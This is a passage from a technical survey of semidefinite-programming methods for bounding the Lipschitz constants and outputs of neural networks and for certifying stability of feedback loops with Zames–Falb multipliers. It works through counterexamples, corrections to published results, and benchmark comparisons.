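These facts fix the limit of any method based on incremental constraints. For one hidden layer, the output changes by W¹ΔW⁰dx for some Δ. Conversely, a suitable bias vector can place the pre-activations at a given input wherever one likes, so every Δ occurs in some ReLU network with the same weights. The smallest bound that is true for all biases is therefore

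L* = max ‖W¹CW⁰‖,

where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector, and C runs over the 2ⁿ diagonal matrices with entries 0 and 1. Only these corners matter because the norm is a convex function of Δ. In a deep network, each hidden layer contributes its own matrix of this kind to the product.

A diagonal T does not always reach L*. Vahedi Noori and colleagues found a counterexample to their initial conjecture that diagonal multipliers might contain all incremental constraints for ReLU. They obtain the complete incremental set by treating v and ṽ as the pre-activations of one layer with 2n ReLUs, which gives the 4ⁿ copositivity conditions mentioned in the section on full-block multipliers.

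Their example is a network with three inputs, two ReLUs in the first hidden layer, one in the second, and two outputs:

W⁰ = [−0.575, 0.420, 0.050; −0.730, 0.200, −1.020], W¹ = [1.120, −0.630], W² = [−0.700; −1.300].

| Constraints on differences | Lipschitz bound | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Diagonal and a new pairwise class | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete set | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |

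Over ten million random pairs of inputs, the network's largest ratio of output change to input change was 1.1817, so the complete set gives the exact constant to the digits shown. The usual substitute for copositivity may lose accuracy with three neurons, but here it evidently lost none.

The formula for L* gives the same number without an SDP. Multiplying each row of W⁰ by the weight in W¹ that follows it gives two vectors, with lengths 0.7995 and 0.8002. Their sum, which corresponds to both neurons being active, has the largest length, 0.8003. Multiplying that length by the length of W², 1.4765, gives 1.1817.

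### Why diagonal weights lose six per cent

The three lengths in this example are nearly equal, and that explains the loss. A symmetric version of the first layer makes the calculation simple. Let

f(x) = φ(r₁ᵀx) − φ(r₂ᵀx),

where r₁ and r₂ are vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60°. Then r₁ − r₂ also has length 1. All three combinations of active neurons give the same slope, and L* = 1.

By symmetry, the best diagonal multiplier gives both neurons the same weight t. The optimum is t = 3/2, with ρ = 9/8. For inputs in the plane of r₁ and r₂, the following identity proves this bound:

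(9/8)‖dx‖² − (dw₁ − dw₂)² − 3Σ_i dw_i(dv_i − dw_i)
= ½(1.5(dv₁ − dv₂) − (dw₁ − dw₂))² + 1.5((dv₁ + dv₂)/2 − (dw₁ + dw₂))².

The resulting bound is √(9/8) ≈ 1.061, and the ratio 1.2528/1.1817 in the example is 1.060.

A full-block multiplier closes this gap. Consider

(4/3)(dv₁² − dv₁dv₂ + dv₂²) − (dw₁ − dw₂)² ≥ 0.

The form is concave in each slope separately, so the vertex test from the section on full-block multipliers applies:

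| Slopes δ₁, δ₂ | Left side |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (4/3)(dv₁² − dv₁dv₂ + dv₂²) |
| 1, 0 | (dv₁ − 2dv₂)²/3 |
| 0, 1 | (2dv₁ − dv₂)²/3 |
| 1, 1 | (dv₁ + dv₂)²/3 |

All four are non-negative. The first term of the inequality is ‖dx‖² for inputs in the plane and at most ‖dx‖² otherwise, so the constraint implies |f(x) − f(x̃)| ≤ ‖dx‖.

The multiplier is thus a copy of the claim. The same trick works for every network with one hidden layer in which the rows of W⁰ are linearly independent. The squared length of the shortest dx that produces a given dv is dvᵀ(W⁰W⁰ᵀ)⁻¹dv, and the inequality

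L*² dvᵀ(W⁰W⁰ᵀ)⁻¹dv − ‖W¹dw‖² ≥ 0

is a valid incremental constraint that proves the bound L*. But confirming its validity means checking 2ⁿ corners, and one could just as well compute the 2ⁿ matrix norms in the definition of L*. For a single global bound on a small network, the complete set therefore offers little that direct enumeration does not.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues see its main use in the search for smaller classes, and they derive one from the full-block inequality (dv₁ − dv₂)² + 2dw₁dw₂ ≥ 0. Adding such terms for all pairs gives the multipliers

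M = [T₂, 0; 0, S₂ − T₂],

where T₂ is symmetric and doubly hyperdominant with row sums of zero, and S₂ is its diagonal part. This is the pairwise class in the table of Lipschitz bounds, where it brought no improvement. The coefficient 2 may be partly to blame, since the inequality remains valid with 4. In the symmetric network above, the version with 2 does not lower the diagonal bound of 1.061 at all, while the version with 4 lowers it to about 1.043.

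### Using the shared activation at each input

The shared activation can still contribute to a Lipschitz bound if its constraints apply to the values at x and at x̃ separately. For example, the network f(x) = φ(2x) − φ(x), with ReLU and no biases, equals φ(x), so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Constraints on differences cannot give a bound below L* = 2, because with suitable biases the first neuron can be active while the second is inactive.

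ReLU also satisfies the pair inequality after scaling the second neuron by 2:

(w₁ − 2w₂)(v₁ − 2v₂ − (w₁ − 2w₂)) ≥ 0.

Here v₁ = 2v₂, so the inequality reduces to −(w₁ − 2w₂)² ≥ 0, which forces w₁ = 2w₂. The same holds at x̃. The output is then w₂ at both inputs, and the slope restriction of the second neuron limits the output's change to |dx|. An SDP that contains the activations at both inputs can combine these steps and prove bounds arbitrarily close to 1.

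This requires an LMI with twice as many activations, and the LMI also needs the constant entry if the network has biases. The local bounds for ReLU networks in the previous section avoid the doubling because they measure the change from one fixed input. Only the other input varies, and the constraints on values apply to it directly.

### Activation functions that mix neurons

Coupled incremental constraints are also valid when the activation function itself acts on several neurons at once. GroupSort divides the pre-activations into groups and sorts each group, and MaxMin is the case with groups of two. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, use two properties of sorting. It never increases the distance between two vectors, and it preserves the sum of the entries. Both carry over to differences, so each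 group satisfies

λ(‖dv‖² − ‖dw‖²) + γ((Σ_i dv_i)² − (Σ_i dw_i)²) ≥ 0

for every λ ≥ 0 and every real γ. The second term is always zero, and it couples all the neurons of a group. With MaxMin, there are two weights for each pair of neurons, as many as in LipSDP-Neuron.

One can also write MaxMin with ReLUs, as max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + φ(x₁ − x₂) and min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − φ(x₂ − x₁). Applied to this form, LipSDP gives ρ = 2 and hence L = √2, although the true constant is 1. A better multiplier for the ReLUs would not lower this bound, because constraints on differences cannot distinguish MaxMin from the same network with biases of 1 added to the pre-activations. In MaxMin the pre-activations are x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so the two ReLUs are never active together. With the biases, both are active near x₁ = x₂, and both outputs change by dx₁, which gives √2 for a change in x₁ alone. The GroupSort constraint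 does distinguish the two networks, and it proves L = 1 with λ = 1 and γ = 0.

### Which later results rest on the refuted class

The refutation does not affect most of the experiments in the LipSDP paper. The comparisons with other methods on handwritten-digit classifiers use LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer. The refutation does affect an experiment that couples increasing numbers of random neuron pairs in a network with 100 hidden neurons, because the bounds reported for coupled neurons are not guaranteed to hold.

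The tanh counterexample also undermines an argument for the accuracy of LipSDP-Network. Fazlyab and colleagues report that its bounds almost coincide with the norm of the product of all weight matrices, which they use as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In the counterexample that product is (−1)(−1) + (1)(−1) = 0, while the true constant is about 0.93, so closeness to the norm is not evidence that a bound is accurate. The norm is also not always a lower bound. With ReLU, φ(x) − φ(−x) equals x, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but the product is 2.

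*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) builds directly on the coupled class. Its method splits LipSDP's large semidefinite condition into smaller overlapping ones, which is faster for deep networks and loses no accuracy. A parameter τ limits how far apart in the numbering two coupled neurons can be. On random networks, the computed bounds fell by at least a factor of ten as τ increased.

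That improvement has no valid proof. In a footnote added after publication, Xue and colleagues acknowledge the counterexample, note that LipSDP has since been amended, and concede that in general only τ = 0 certifies the Lipschitz constant. Some of the values computed with larger τ may still lie above the true constants, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it. The decomposition remains correct, and with τ = 0 it computes the same bounds as LipSDP-Neuron.

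Other later work restricts T to diagonal matrices. The GroupSort paper states in a footnote that the coupled lemma is incorrect. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, insert explicit diagonal matrices into the LipSDP condition to derive bounds that need no SDP solver. Such bounds are guaranteed only if the matrices come from a valid class, so the restriction matters even when no solver searches over T.

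The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) also gives the diagonal class, and its formula is correct. However, it cites the original lemma as the source, and its account of LipSDP does not mention the error. A reader who follows the citation to the original version of the lemma will find the coupling terms and a claimed proof that they are valid.

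## Output bounds for feedforward networks

The coupled multipliers that fail for Lipschitz bounds are valid for bounds on a network's outputs, because an output bound concerns one input at a time, and at a single input every neuron applies the same φ to its own pre-activation. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced them for this purpose in DeepSDP, the SDP described in the first section.

### Biases and pairs across layers

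For a network with ℓ hidden layers, DeepSDP stacks the input x⁰ and the outputs of all hidden layers into one vector **x** = (x⁰, x¹, …, x^ℓ). The pre-activations of the whole network are then v = A**x** + b and the activations are w = B**x**. Here A contains the weight matrices, b contains all the biases, and B picks the activations out of **x**. With a 1 as an additional last entry, everything becomes linear:

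[v; w; 1] = [A, b; B, 0; 0, 1] [**x**; 1].

Substituting this into a quadratic constraint gives the matrix M_mid of the first section for any number of layers. If a_i is row i of A, then

v_i − v_j = (a_i − a_j)**x** + (b_i − b_j),

so the pair inequality for neurons i and j contains the term (b_i − b_j)(w_i − w_j). This term is linear in **x**, and its coefficients go into the last row and column of the matrix.

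The pair inequality holds for any two points on the graph of φ, so it still holds when the biases shift the two points at which the network evaluates φ. LipSDP works with the difference between two inputs, which cancels the biases and loses the information about where the points lie on the graph.

The tanh network that served as a counterexample to LipSDP-Network illustrates the difference. Its pre-activations are v₁ = −x − 1 and v₂ = −x + 1, and its output is f(x) = w₂ − w₁ − 0.5. The biases make v₂ − v₁ equal to 2 for every x. With g = w₂ − w₁, the pair inequality is g(2 − g) ≥ 0, so g lies in [0, 2] and f in [−0.5, 1.5]. The true range is from −0.5 to about 1.02, so the bound is correct for all x and its lower end is exact. This bound uses the same matrix T = [1, −1; −1, 1] that gave the false proof that the function is constant. The sector inequalities alone give no finite bound here,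 since they allow w₁ = −x − 1 and w₂ = 0 for arbitrarily large x.

Nothing in this argument requires the two neurons to be in the same layer. Fazlyab and colleagues compare the network to a dynamical system in which the layer number plays the role of time and the same nonlinearity acts at every step. Take a network with one neuron in each of two layers, w₁ = φ(x) and f(x) = w₂ = φ(1 − w₁), where φ has slope in [0,1] and φ(0) = 0. At x = 1, the sector inequalities are

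w₁(1 − w₁) ≥ 0 and w₂(1 − w₁ − w₂) ≥ 0.

The sector inequalities allow w = (0, 1), so no diagonal multiplier proves a bound below 1. Since v₁ − v₂ = w₁, the pair inequality is (w₁ − w₂)w₂ ≥ 0. Adding it to the second sector inequality gives w₂(1 − 2w₂) ≥ 0, and hence f(1) ≤ 1/2. The activation function min(v, 1/2) reaches this value, so the bound is tight for the class. The output is about 0.23 for tanh and 0 for ReLU.

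*Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) allows only a diagonal T in DeepSDP. A footnote cites a counterexample as proof that no other T is valid, but this appears to be the counterexample to LipSDP, which concerns differences between two inputs. If so, the restriction is unnecessary and reduces accuracy.

### The constraint for ReLU

For ReLU, DeepSDP adds up four kinds of term:

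Σ_i λ_i w_i(v_i − w_i) + Σ_i ν_i(w_i − v_i) + Σ_i η_i w_i + Σ_{i<j} λ_ij (w_i − w_j)(v_i − v_j − w_i + w_j) ≥ 0.

The weights ν_i belong to w ≥ v and the weights η_i to w ≥ 0. Both inequalities are linear, so they need the constant entry. As before, the weights λ_i on the equalities can have either sign. Only the last sum, with λ_ij ≥ 0, comes from repetition. As a matrix acting on (v, w, 1), the doubled sum is

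[0, T, −ν; T, −2T, ν + η; −νᵀ, (ν + η)ᵀ, 0],

where T combines the weights as in LipSDP-Network.

For ReLU, even the last sum adds no independent information, because each pair term reduces to the products w_i r_j + w_j r_i, with r = w − v as before. It should still be included in the SDP, because the solver can add the given inequalities but cannot multiply them. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) treats the pair terms as valid cuts, which are redundant in the exact problem but can tighten its relaxation.

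The network f(x) = φ(2x) − φ(x) from the first section shows how the terms share the work. With ReLU and x in [−1, 1], the true range of f is [0, 1]. The single-neuron terms are enough for the upper end. Since w₁² = 2xw₁,

0 ≤ (w₁ − x − 1)² = x² + 1 + 2x − 2w₁,

so w₁ ≤ x + 1, and with w₂ ≥ x this gives f(x) ≤ 1. At the lower end they prove only f(x) ≥ −1/2. Here the pair term helps, because the equalities for the two neurons turn it into

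(w₁ − w₂)(x − w₁ + w₂) = −½(w₁ − 2w₂)².

This can be non-negative only if w₁ = 2w₂. Then f(x) = w₂ ≥ 0, and the SDP can prove lower bounds arbitrarily close to 0.

Interval bounds often show that a neuron is active, or inactive, for every input in the set. If two neurons are both always active or both always inactive, their pair term is zero, so λ_ij can also be negative, which Fazlyab and colleagues count as an extra way to tighten the bound. Substituting w_i = v_i for the active neurons and w_i = 0 for the inactive ones directly into the network makes these terms vanish, and gives a bound at least as tight with a smaller matrix. Implementers should check the matrix printed for the version with local bounds. Its lower-right block omits the weights λ_i, although the derivation in the appendix includes them, and with a negative λ_i the printed constraint is false at v_i = w_i = 1.

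The same constraint appears in two related methods. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) starts from an ellipsoid that contains a random input with a given probability and computes an ellipsoid that contains the output with at least that probability. *Reach-SDP* (2020) bounds the states that a system with a neural network controller can reach. It expresses the limits on the control signal as two more ReLU layers, so the neurons in these layers can form pairs with the rest.

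### Local slope ranges

Interval bounds also narrow the range of slopes that a smooth activation function can have at a given neuron. In their tutorial, Fazlyab and colleagues use the smallest and largest derivatives of φ on an interval as slope limits for any two points in that interval. A pair inequality compares points from two neurons' intervals, so its slope limits must hold between any point in one interval and any point in the other. The derivative's range on an interval containing both always gives valid limits, but they may be much wider than the limits for either neuron alone.

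The slope of tanh lies between 0.010 and 0.071 on [2, 3], and between 0.786 and 1 on [−0.5, 0.5]. For two tanh neurons, each neuron's own constraint limits how far w_i can be from its value at the midpoint of its interval. The table shows the resulting limits on w₂ − w₁, first for two neurons with the same interval and then for two with separate intervals.

| Constraint | Both in [2, 3], at v = (3, 3) | In [−0.5, 0.5] and [2, 3], at v = (0.5, 3) |
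|---|---|---|
| Each neuron's own slope range | −0.030 to 0.030 | 0.492 to 0.629 |
| Pair, slope range of the joint interval | 0 | 0.025 to 2.5 |
| Pair, slopes of the joining lines | 0 | 0.533 to 1.426 |
| True value | 0 | 0.533 |

If both neurons have the same interval, the pair inequality can use the narrow local range and removes all the remaining uncertainty at this point. With separate intervals, the joint range is [0.010, 1], and the two neurons' own constraints already imply the pair inequality. Using the first neuron's range for the pair would be unsound, because the line from v = 0.5 to v = 3 has slope 0.213, which is below that range's lower limit of 0.786.

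The third row of the table recovers some of the loss. Lines joining the two separate intervals have slopes between 0.213 and 0.570, which is a valid range for this pair. Every pair has its own weight λ_ij, so every pair can also have its own slope limits α_ij and β_ij:

(w_i − w_j − α_ij(v_i − v_j))(β_ij(v_i − v_j) − w_i + w_j) ≥ 0.

DeepSDP doesn't go this far. Its local version for ReLU gives each neuron its own slope range but keeps the global limits in the pair terms. This loosens the bounds only slightly, because a neuron that can switch between active and inactive has the slope range [0, 1] however narrow its interval is. Local bounds still reduce the benefit of coupling for ReLU, but less directly. Tighter intervals fix the state of more neurons, which then drop out of the SDP, and leave less uncertainty about the remaining neurons for the coupling to remove.

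### Measured gains

Only two papers appear to compare output bounds with and without coupling, and only one of them gives numbers. In the first, the DeepSDP paper, Fazlyab and colleagues computed six-sided polygons around the outputs of random ReLU networks. The networks had two inputs, two outputs and 10 neurons per layer, and the inputs were within 0.1 of (1, 1) in each coordinate. The plots show tighter polygons with the pair terms, especially for deep networks. They report that removing the pairs within a layer caused no visible loss, whereas coupling was "very effective" across several layers. Most of the pairs were redundant, and the paper leaves open how to tell in advance which ones are useful.

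A table in the same paper compares DeepSDP with other methods, but it is unclear from the table whether the pair terms were included. For random networks with 10 inputs and one hidden layer, the average bound was 1.12 and the exact maximum was 1.07, so there was little room for improvement with or without the pair terms. For two hidden layers, the average bound was 2.52 and the exact maximum was 2.04.

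Coupling within a layer can also fail when there is room. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be vectors of length 1 in the plane, at 120° to each other, and let

f(x) = Σ_i (φ(a_iᵀx) + φ(−a_iᵀx)) = Σ_i |a_iᵀx|,

with six ReLUs in one layer. On the disc ‖x‖ ≤ 1, the maximum of f is 2. The single-neuron terms prove a bound of 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, and adding all the pair terms and all the ReLU products does not lower it.

To see why, let x be a random point on the unit circle and replace every ReLU output by w_i = v_i/2 + 1/√8. These are not the true ReLU outputs, but they satisfy every constraint on average. For instance, w_i² and w_i v_i both average 1/4, and no product of entries of w and r has a negative average. A certificate is a weighted sum of constraints, so its bound must be at least the average output of this substitute network, which is 6/√8 ≈ 2.12.

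The example also contradicts a theorem of Azuma and colleagues that DeepSDP without pair terms is exact for every ReLU network with one hidden layer and an ellipsoidal input set. The proof treats coefficients that depend on the solution as constants. The paper's result for a single neuron does not have this problem, but with only one neuron there are no pairs to couple.

The numbers come from *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026). The paper's main method computes quadratic constraints for a given activation function. It fits candidate inequalities to sample points on and off the function's graph, then keeps those that a solver can prove using sums of squares. ReLU doesn't need this step because its three defining conditions are already exact. For ReLU networks, the paper instead reduces the looseness caused by treating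 neurons separately.

It divides the neurons whose state is not fixed into blocks of at most 10, which may span layers. Each block gets the copositive multiplier of Vahedi Noori and colleagues, with free weights on the equalities and the usual substitute for copositivity. The test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs. The table gives the average width of the interval computed for each output, and the average solver time to compute one end of an interval.

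| Constraints | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | y₅ | Time per bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 182.2 | 150.0 | 156.3 | 179.5 | 172.2 | 8.3 s |
| With coupled blocks | 128.2 | 107.9 | 110.9 | 126.4 | 120.5 | 239 s |
| With coupled blocks and tighter local bounds | 93.1 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 258 s |

Coupling makes the intervals 28% to 30% narrower but takes 29 times as long. Even if none of the 300 neurons had a fixed state, the blocks would contain only 1,350 of the 44,850 possible pairs, so coupling a small share of the pairs can be useful.

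It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the shared activation. Besides the pair terms, the block multipliers contain the products w_i w_j and r_i r_j, which do not require a shared activation. Blocks of 10 also consist mostly of neurons from the same layer, where Fazlyab and colleagues saw no benefit from pair terms. The products may therefore account for much of the improvement, but no run separates their effect from that of the pair terms.

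The tighter local bounds used in the last row of the table improve the output bounds by about as much again. To get them, Khalife and colleagues enclose the outputs of each hidden layer in a polytope, computed with one SDP per face, and derive the next layer's intervals from it. The times in the table exclude this step, which takes 0.03 to 14.2 seconds per face, depending on the layer. The polytopes narrow the intervals by an average of 39.3% in the fifth hidden layer and 61.9% in the sixth, compared with plain interval arithmetic. If they also bound sums and differences of two neurons' outputs, the reduction in the deepest layer is 96% to 98%.

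The paper does not use coupling in these intermediate SDPs because the improvement typically did not justify the extra computation. It also reports no run with tighter local bounds and uncoupled neurons. Such a run would show whether coupling gains less than 28% once the local bounds are good, which is possible because coupling and tighter local bounds compete.

Even without coupling, the SDP keeps most of its advantage over faster tools. For y₁, the verifier NNV gave an average width of 332.0 and the bound-propagation method α-CROWN gave 373.3, each within six seconds per network. The uncoupled SDP gave 182.2.

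For tanh networks, describing each neuron more precisely made the output bounds much tighter. Khalife and colleagues compared nine verified constraints per neuron with the two standard ones, w(v − w) ≥ 0 and w² ≤ 1, on random networks with 10 to 40 inputs and two to six hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. Across the 27 combinations of sizes, the standard constraints gave output intervals between 38.7% and 94.8% wider. On the largest networks, the verified constraints took 378 seconds and the standard ones 17.6. Neither set couples neurons, so the experiment does not show how much pair terms would further tighten the bounds for a smooth activation function.

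## Zames–Falb multipliers for recurrent networks and feedback loops

In a deep feedforward network, neurons in different layers can form pairs because every layer applies the same φ. A feedback loop has many more pairs because it applies φ again at every time step. After T + 1 steps, a loop with n neurons produces n(T + 1) points on the graph of φ, and the pair inequality holds for any two of them. Zames–Falb multipliers couple points from different times. Control engineers call such multipliers dynamic, and call multipliers that use only one time step static.

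### Coupling values across time

As before, let s = v − w. For a single neuron, the rearrangement inequality implies

Σ_k w(k)s(k) ≥ Σ_k w(k)s(k − j)

for every delay j, because a delay only pairs the same numbers in a different order. Turner derives a continuous-time version, the area inequality, from the convex function F mentioned earlier. A delay does not change the integral of F over all time, so the F terms cancel.

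A layer of n neurons needs one n × n matrix for each delay. Choose a horizon N, the longest delay to consider, and matrices Q_−N, …, Q_N. At time k, the multiplier contributes

m(k) = w(k)ᵀQ₀s(k) + Σ_{j=1}^{N} [w(k)ᵀQ_j s(k − j) + w(k − j)ᵀQ_−j s(k)],

where values from before time 0 count as zero. Now stack the values of the whole run, newest first, so that w̄ = (w(T), …, w(0)), and s̄ likewise. The sum of m(k) from k = 0 to T is w̄ᵀQ̄s̄. For N = 1 and T = 2, the matrix is

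Q̄ = [Q₀, Q₁, 0; Q_−1, Q₀, Q₁; 0, Q_−1, Q₀].

The same block appears all along each diagonal because the weights depend only on the delay. Such a matrix is called block-Toeplitz. It is doubly hyperdominant under these conditions:

- Every entry of Q_j with j ≠ 0 is non-positive, and so is every off-diagonal entry of Q₀.
- The sum Q_−N + … + Q_N has non-negative row and column sums.

The first condition gives Q̄ the required signs. Each row of Q̄ contains a row of Q₀ and the corresponding rows of some of the other Q_j. Some of these other rows are missing near the start and end of the run, but their entries are non-positive, so leaving them out can only raise the row sum. The same holds for the columns. The static result then applies to all n(T + 1) points at once, so w̄ᵀQ̄s̄ ≥ 0. Vahedi Noori and colleagues gave this proof in 2026. If φ is odd, Q̄ only has to be doubly dominant.

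The running total of m(k) is guaranteed to be non-negative, but a single m(k) can be negative. For one neuron with φ(v) = v/2, setting Q₀ = 1, Q₁ = −1 and Q_−1 = 0 gives m(k) = w(k)(s(k) − s(k − 1)). If v(0) = 4 and v(1) = 2, then m(0) = 4 and m(1) = −1. A constraint on such a running total is an integral quadratic constraint (IQC). It is hard if it holds at every time T, and soft if it holds only for the infinite sum.

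The matrices Q₁, …, Q_N pair the current output with earlier values of s and form the causal part of the multiplier. The matrices Q_−1, …, Q_−N pair earlier outputs with the current s. They form the anticausal part, because the operator that computes Σ_j Q_j s(k − j) would need future values of s. A certificate does not have to look ahead, since it can add each product to the total once the later of the two values is available. Multipliers with both parts are called acausal. Even the pair inequality for two consecutive steps,

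(w(k) − w(k − 1))(s(k) − s(k − 1)) ≥ 0,

needs both parts, because it contains w(k)s(k − 1) and w(k − 1)s(k).

Finding a good multiplier is difficult in continuous time because the unknown is a whole function of time with a condition on its integral. In discrete time, the unknowns are the entries of the Q_j, and the conditions on them are linear. A finite horizon is also sufficient in principle. *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers* (Carrasco, Heath and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for a single nonlinearity, a multiplier with a long enough finite horizon can replace any multiplier with infinite memory.

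For ReLU, w and r = w − v are non-negative at every time, so the inequalities w_i(k)w_j(k − l) ≥ 0, r_i(k)r_j(k − l) ≥ 0 and w_i(k)r_j(k − l) ≥ 0 hold for all neurons and all delays l. As in the static case, they make the conditions on row and column sums unnecessary. The formula in the 2026 paper gives w_i(k)w_j(k − l) and w_j(k)w_i(k − l) the same weight. Transposing the blocks in the first column of the weight matrices would let the two weights differ while keeping the constraint valid.

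### From a running total to a certificate

The static LMI of the first section needs only the state x(k) and the current signals. A dynamic multiplier also needs the last N values of v and w, so a filter stores them. The extended state x̂(k) contains x(k) and these 2nN stored numbers, and the stored energy becomes V(x̂) = x̂ᵀPx̂ with P ⪰ 0. The LMI then implies

V(x̂(k+1)) − V(x̂(k)) + ‖e(k)‖² + m(k) ≤ γ²‖d(k)‖².

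Summing this from k = 0 to T, with the filter initially empty, proves the gain bound and stability as in the static case. The only difference is that a single m(k) can be negative, so the argument relies on the running total of m(k).

This argument needs a hard constraint because it stops at an arbitrary time T. Pauli and colleagues proved in 2021 that acausal Zames–Falb multipliers satisfy such a constraint. The older IQC theory of Megretski and Rantzer also accepts soft constraints and does not require P ⪰ 0, but it proves input-output stability, not convergence of the state. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* that P ⪰ 0 holds automatically if the multiplier is purely causal or purely anticausal. In their example with slope-restricted functions, dropping the condition hardly changed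 the results.

A longer horizon never worsens the best bound, since the additional Q_j can be zero. The proof in the 2026 paper also pads P with zeros, so the larger LMI holds only non-strictly (⪯ 0). Replacing those zeros with small positive entries fixes this.

Lifting, an alternative to the filter, cuts time into windows of N steps, stacks the values of each signal within a window, and computes how the linear part maps the state at the start of the window to the state at its end. The result is a static problem with nN neurons that share φ, so every static multiplier class for repeated functions applies to it. Ebihara and colleagues, whose own stability tests are static, suggested lifting to include dynamic multipliers. Vahedi Noori and colleagues did this in 2024 with a form of lifting that keeps the dimension of x.

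Lifting can weight every pair of values within a window separately, but it never pairs values from different windows, and its stored energy depends only on x. The filter moves along with time, so it pairs each value with all values up to N steps earlier, and its energy can also depend on the stored values, but its weights depend only on the delay. No one has yet proved which method is stronger, but the filter gave clearly better results in both published comparisons.

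### One neuron and the linear limit

The first comparison uses a loop with one neuron. Its linear part has the transfer function (2z + 0.92)/(z² − 0.5z), and negative feedback with strength α gives, from the second step on,

v(k+1) = 0.5 v(k) − α(2w(k) + 0.92 w(k − 1)).

The task is to find the largest α up to which the loop is guaranteed to be stable. The table groups the results of the 2024 and 2025 papers by the number of time steps a multiplier spans. In the 2025 paper, a column labelled N appears to use a filter with N − 1 delays, because the values for N = 1 match the static ones to within the search tolerance.

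| Constraints | 1 step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope-restricted, lifting | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 0.8072 | 0.8484 | 0.8636 | 0.8820 | 0.8911 |
| Slope-restricted, filter | 0.6500 | 0.9094 | 0.9109 | 0.9109 | – | – | – |
| ReLU, lifting | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 1.173 | 2.216 | 4.300 | 33.47 | 181.5 |
| ReLU, filter | 0.6504 | 1.455 | 169.7 | 221.2 | – | – | – |

With lifting over 12 steps, the entire search for the largest α took 4.3 seconds for slope-restricted functions and 5.3 seconds for ReLU.

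The ReLU values far exceed 1.087, the value of α at which the loop with φ(v) = v becomes unstable. That linear loop has two poles whose product is 0.92α, and they reach the unit circle when the product reaches 1. The identity function has slope 1, so no multiplier valid for all functions with slope in [0,1] can prove stability beyond 1.087. This limit does not apply to the ReLU products because they are not valid for the identity function, whose output can be negative.

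The ReLU loop is stable for every α ≥ 0. The static certificate covers α < 1/4, so suppose α ≥ 1/4. If v(k) ≤ 0, then w(k) = 0, and the recursion gives v(k+1) ≤ 0 because w(k − 1) cannot be negative. If v(k) > 0, then w(k) = v(k) and v(k+1) ≤ (0.5 − 2α)v(k) ≤ 0. In both cases, the neuron soon switches off permanently, and v then halves at every step. The linear loop becomes unstable through a growing oscillation around zero, but ReLU cuts off the positive feedback signal that would sustain it. Vahedi Noori and colleagues checked their result by simulating the loop at α = 100 from 20 random starting states, all of which led back to zero.

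The same proof works with multipliers. Multiplying the recursion for v(k) by w(k), and using w(k)v(k) = w(k)², gives

w(k)² + (2α − ½)w(k)w(k − 1) + ½w(k)r(k − 1) + 0.92α w(k)w(k − 2) = 0.

For α ≥ 1/4, no term can be negative, so w(k) = 0. The products in this equation span three time steps, so in exact arithmetic the filter LMI with three steps has a solution for every α ≥ 1/4. The reported limits of 169.7 and 221.2 must therefore come from the solver's numerical accuracy.

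Lifting is limited for a different reason. When the neuron switches off, v can swing to a negative value whose size is proportional to α, and then halve at each step. A quadratic energy has the same value at v and −v, so it can fall over a window only if the window is long enough for the halving to undo the swing. Each extra step should therefore allow about twice the α, which fits the values from 3 to 8 steps. By that pattern, 12 steps would allow an α above 500. The search stopped at 200, but the reported value is only 181.5, so numerical accuracy probably also limited the result.

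### The true limit for slope-restricted functions

The filter results for slope-restricted functions level off at 0.9109, but the 2024 paper cites 1.087 as the margin that earlier work proved for this class with Zames–Falb multipliers. The 2025 paper does not explain the difference.

A counterexample explains it. The function φ(v) = max(−1, v) has slope in [0,1] and is zero at zero. At α = 175/192 ≈ 0.9115, the loop with this function has a solution that repeats every three steps:

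| Step | v | w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.161 | 2.161 |
| 2 | −2.021 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |

Each step satisfies the recursion. For example, 0.5 · 2.161 − 0.9115 · (2 · 2.161 − 0.92) = −2.021. The solution never decays, so the margin for the whole class cannot exceed 0.9115. Similar solutions exist for every larger α. The filter's 0.9109, reached with one delay, is therefore within 0.1% of the best possible value.

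The cited value of 1.087 cannot hold for all slope-restricted functions. It may come from a search that assumed φ is odd, but max(−1, v) is not odd. Such examples refute the discrete-time Kalman conjecture that a loop is stable for every slope-restricted function if it is stable for every linear function in the slope range. *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* (2020) gives a systematic way to find these counterexamples, using the conditions under which no Zames–Falb multiplier exists.

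Turner regards the existence of a Zames–Falb multiplier as fairly close to a necessary condition for stability across the whole class, and this loop fits that view. The 2026 paper cited earlier shows that the condition is not exactly necessary in general, since some stable Lur'e systems fail the test.

### Gain bounds for two neurons

The 2024 paper also bounds the gain of a loop with four states and two neurons. Increasing the lifting from one step to six lowers the bound from 34.4 to 4.26 for slope-restricted functions and from 7.56 to 3.13 for ReLU. The longest of these computations took 1.25 seconds.

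In 2026, Vahedi Noori and colleagues compared filtering with lifting on another two-neuron loop. The filter has horizon N and the lifted window has N + 1 steps, so both span the same stretch of time.

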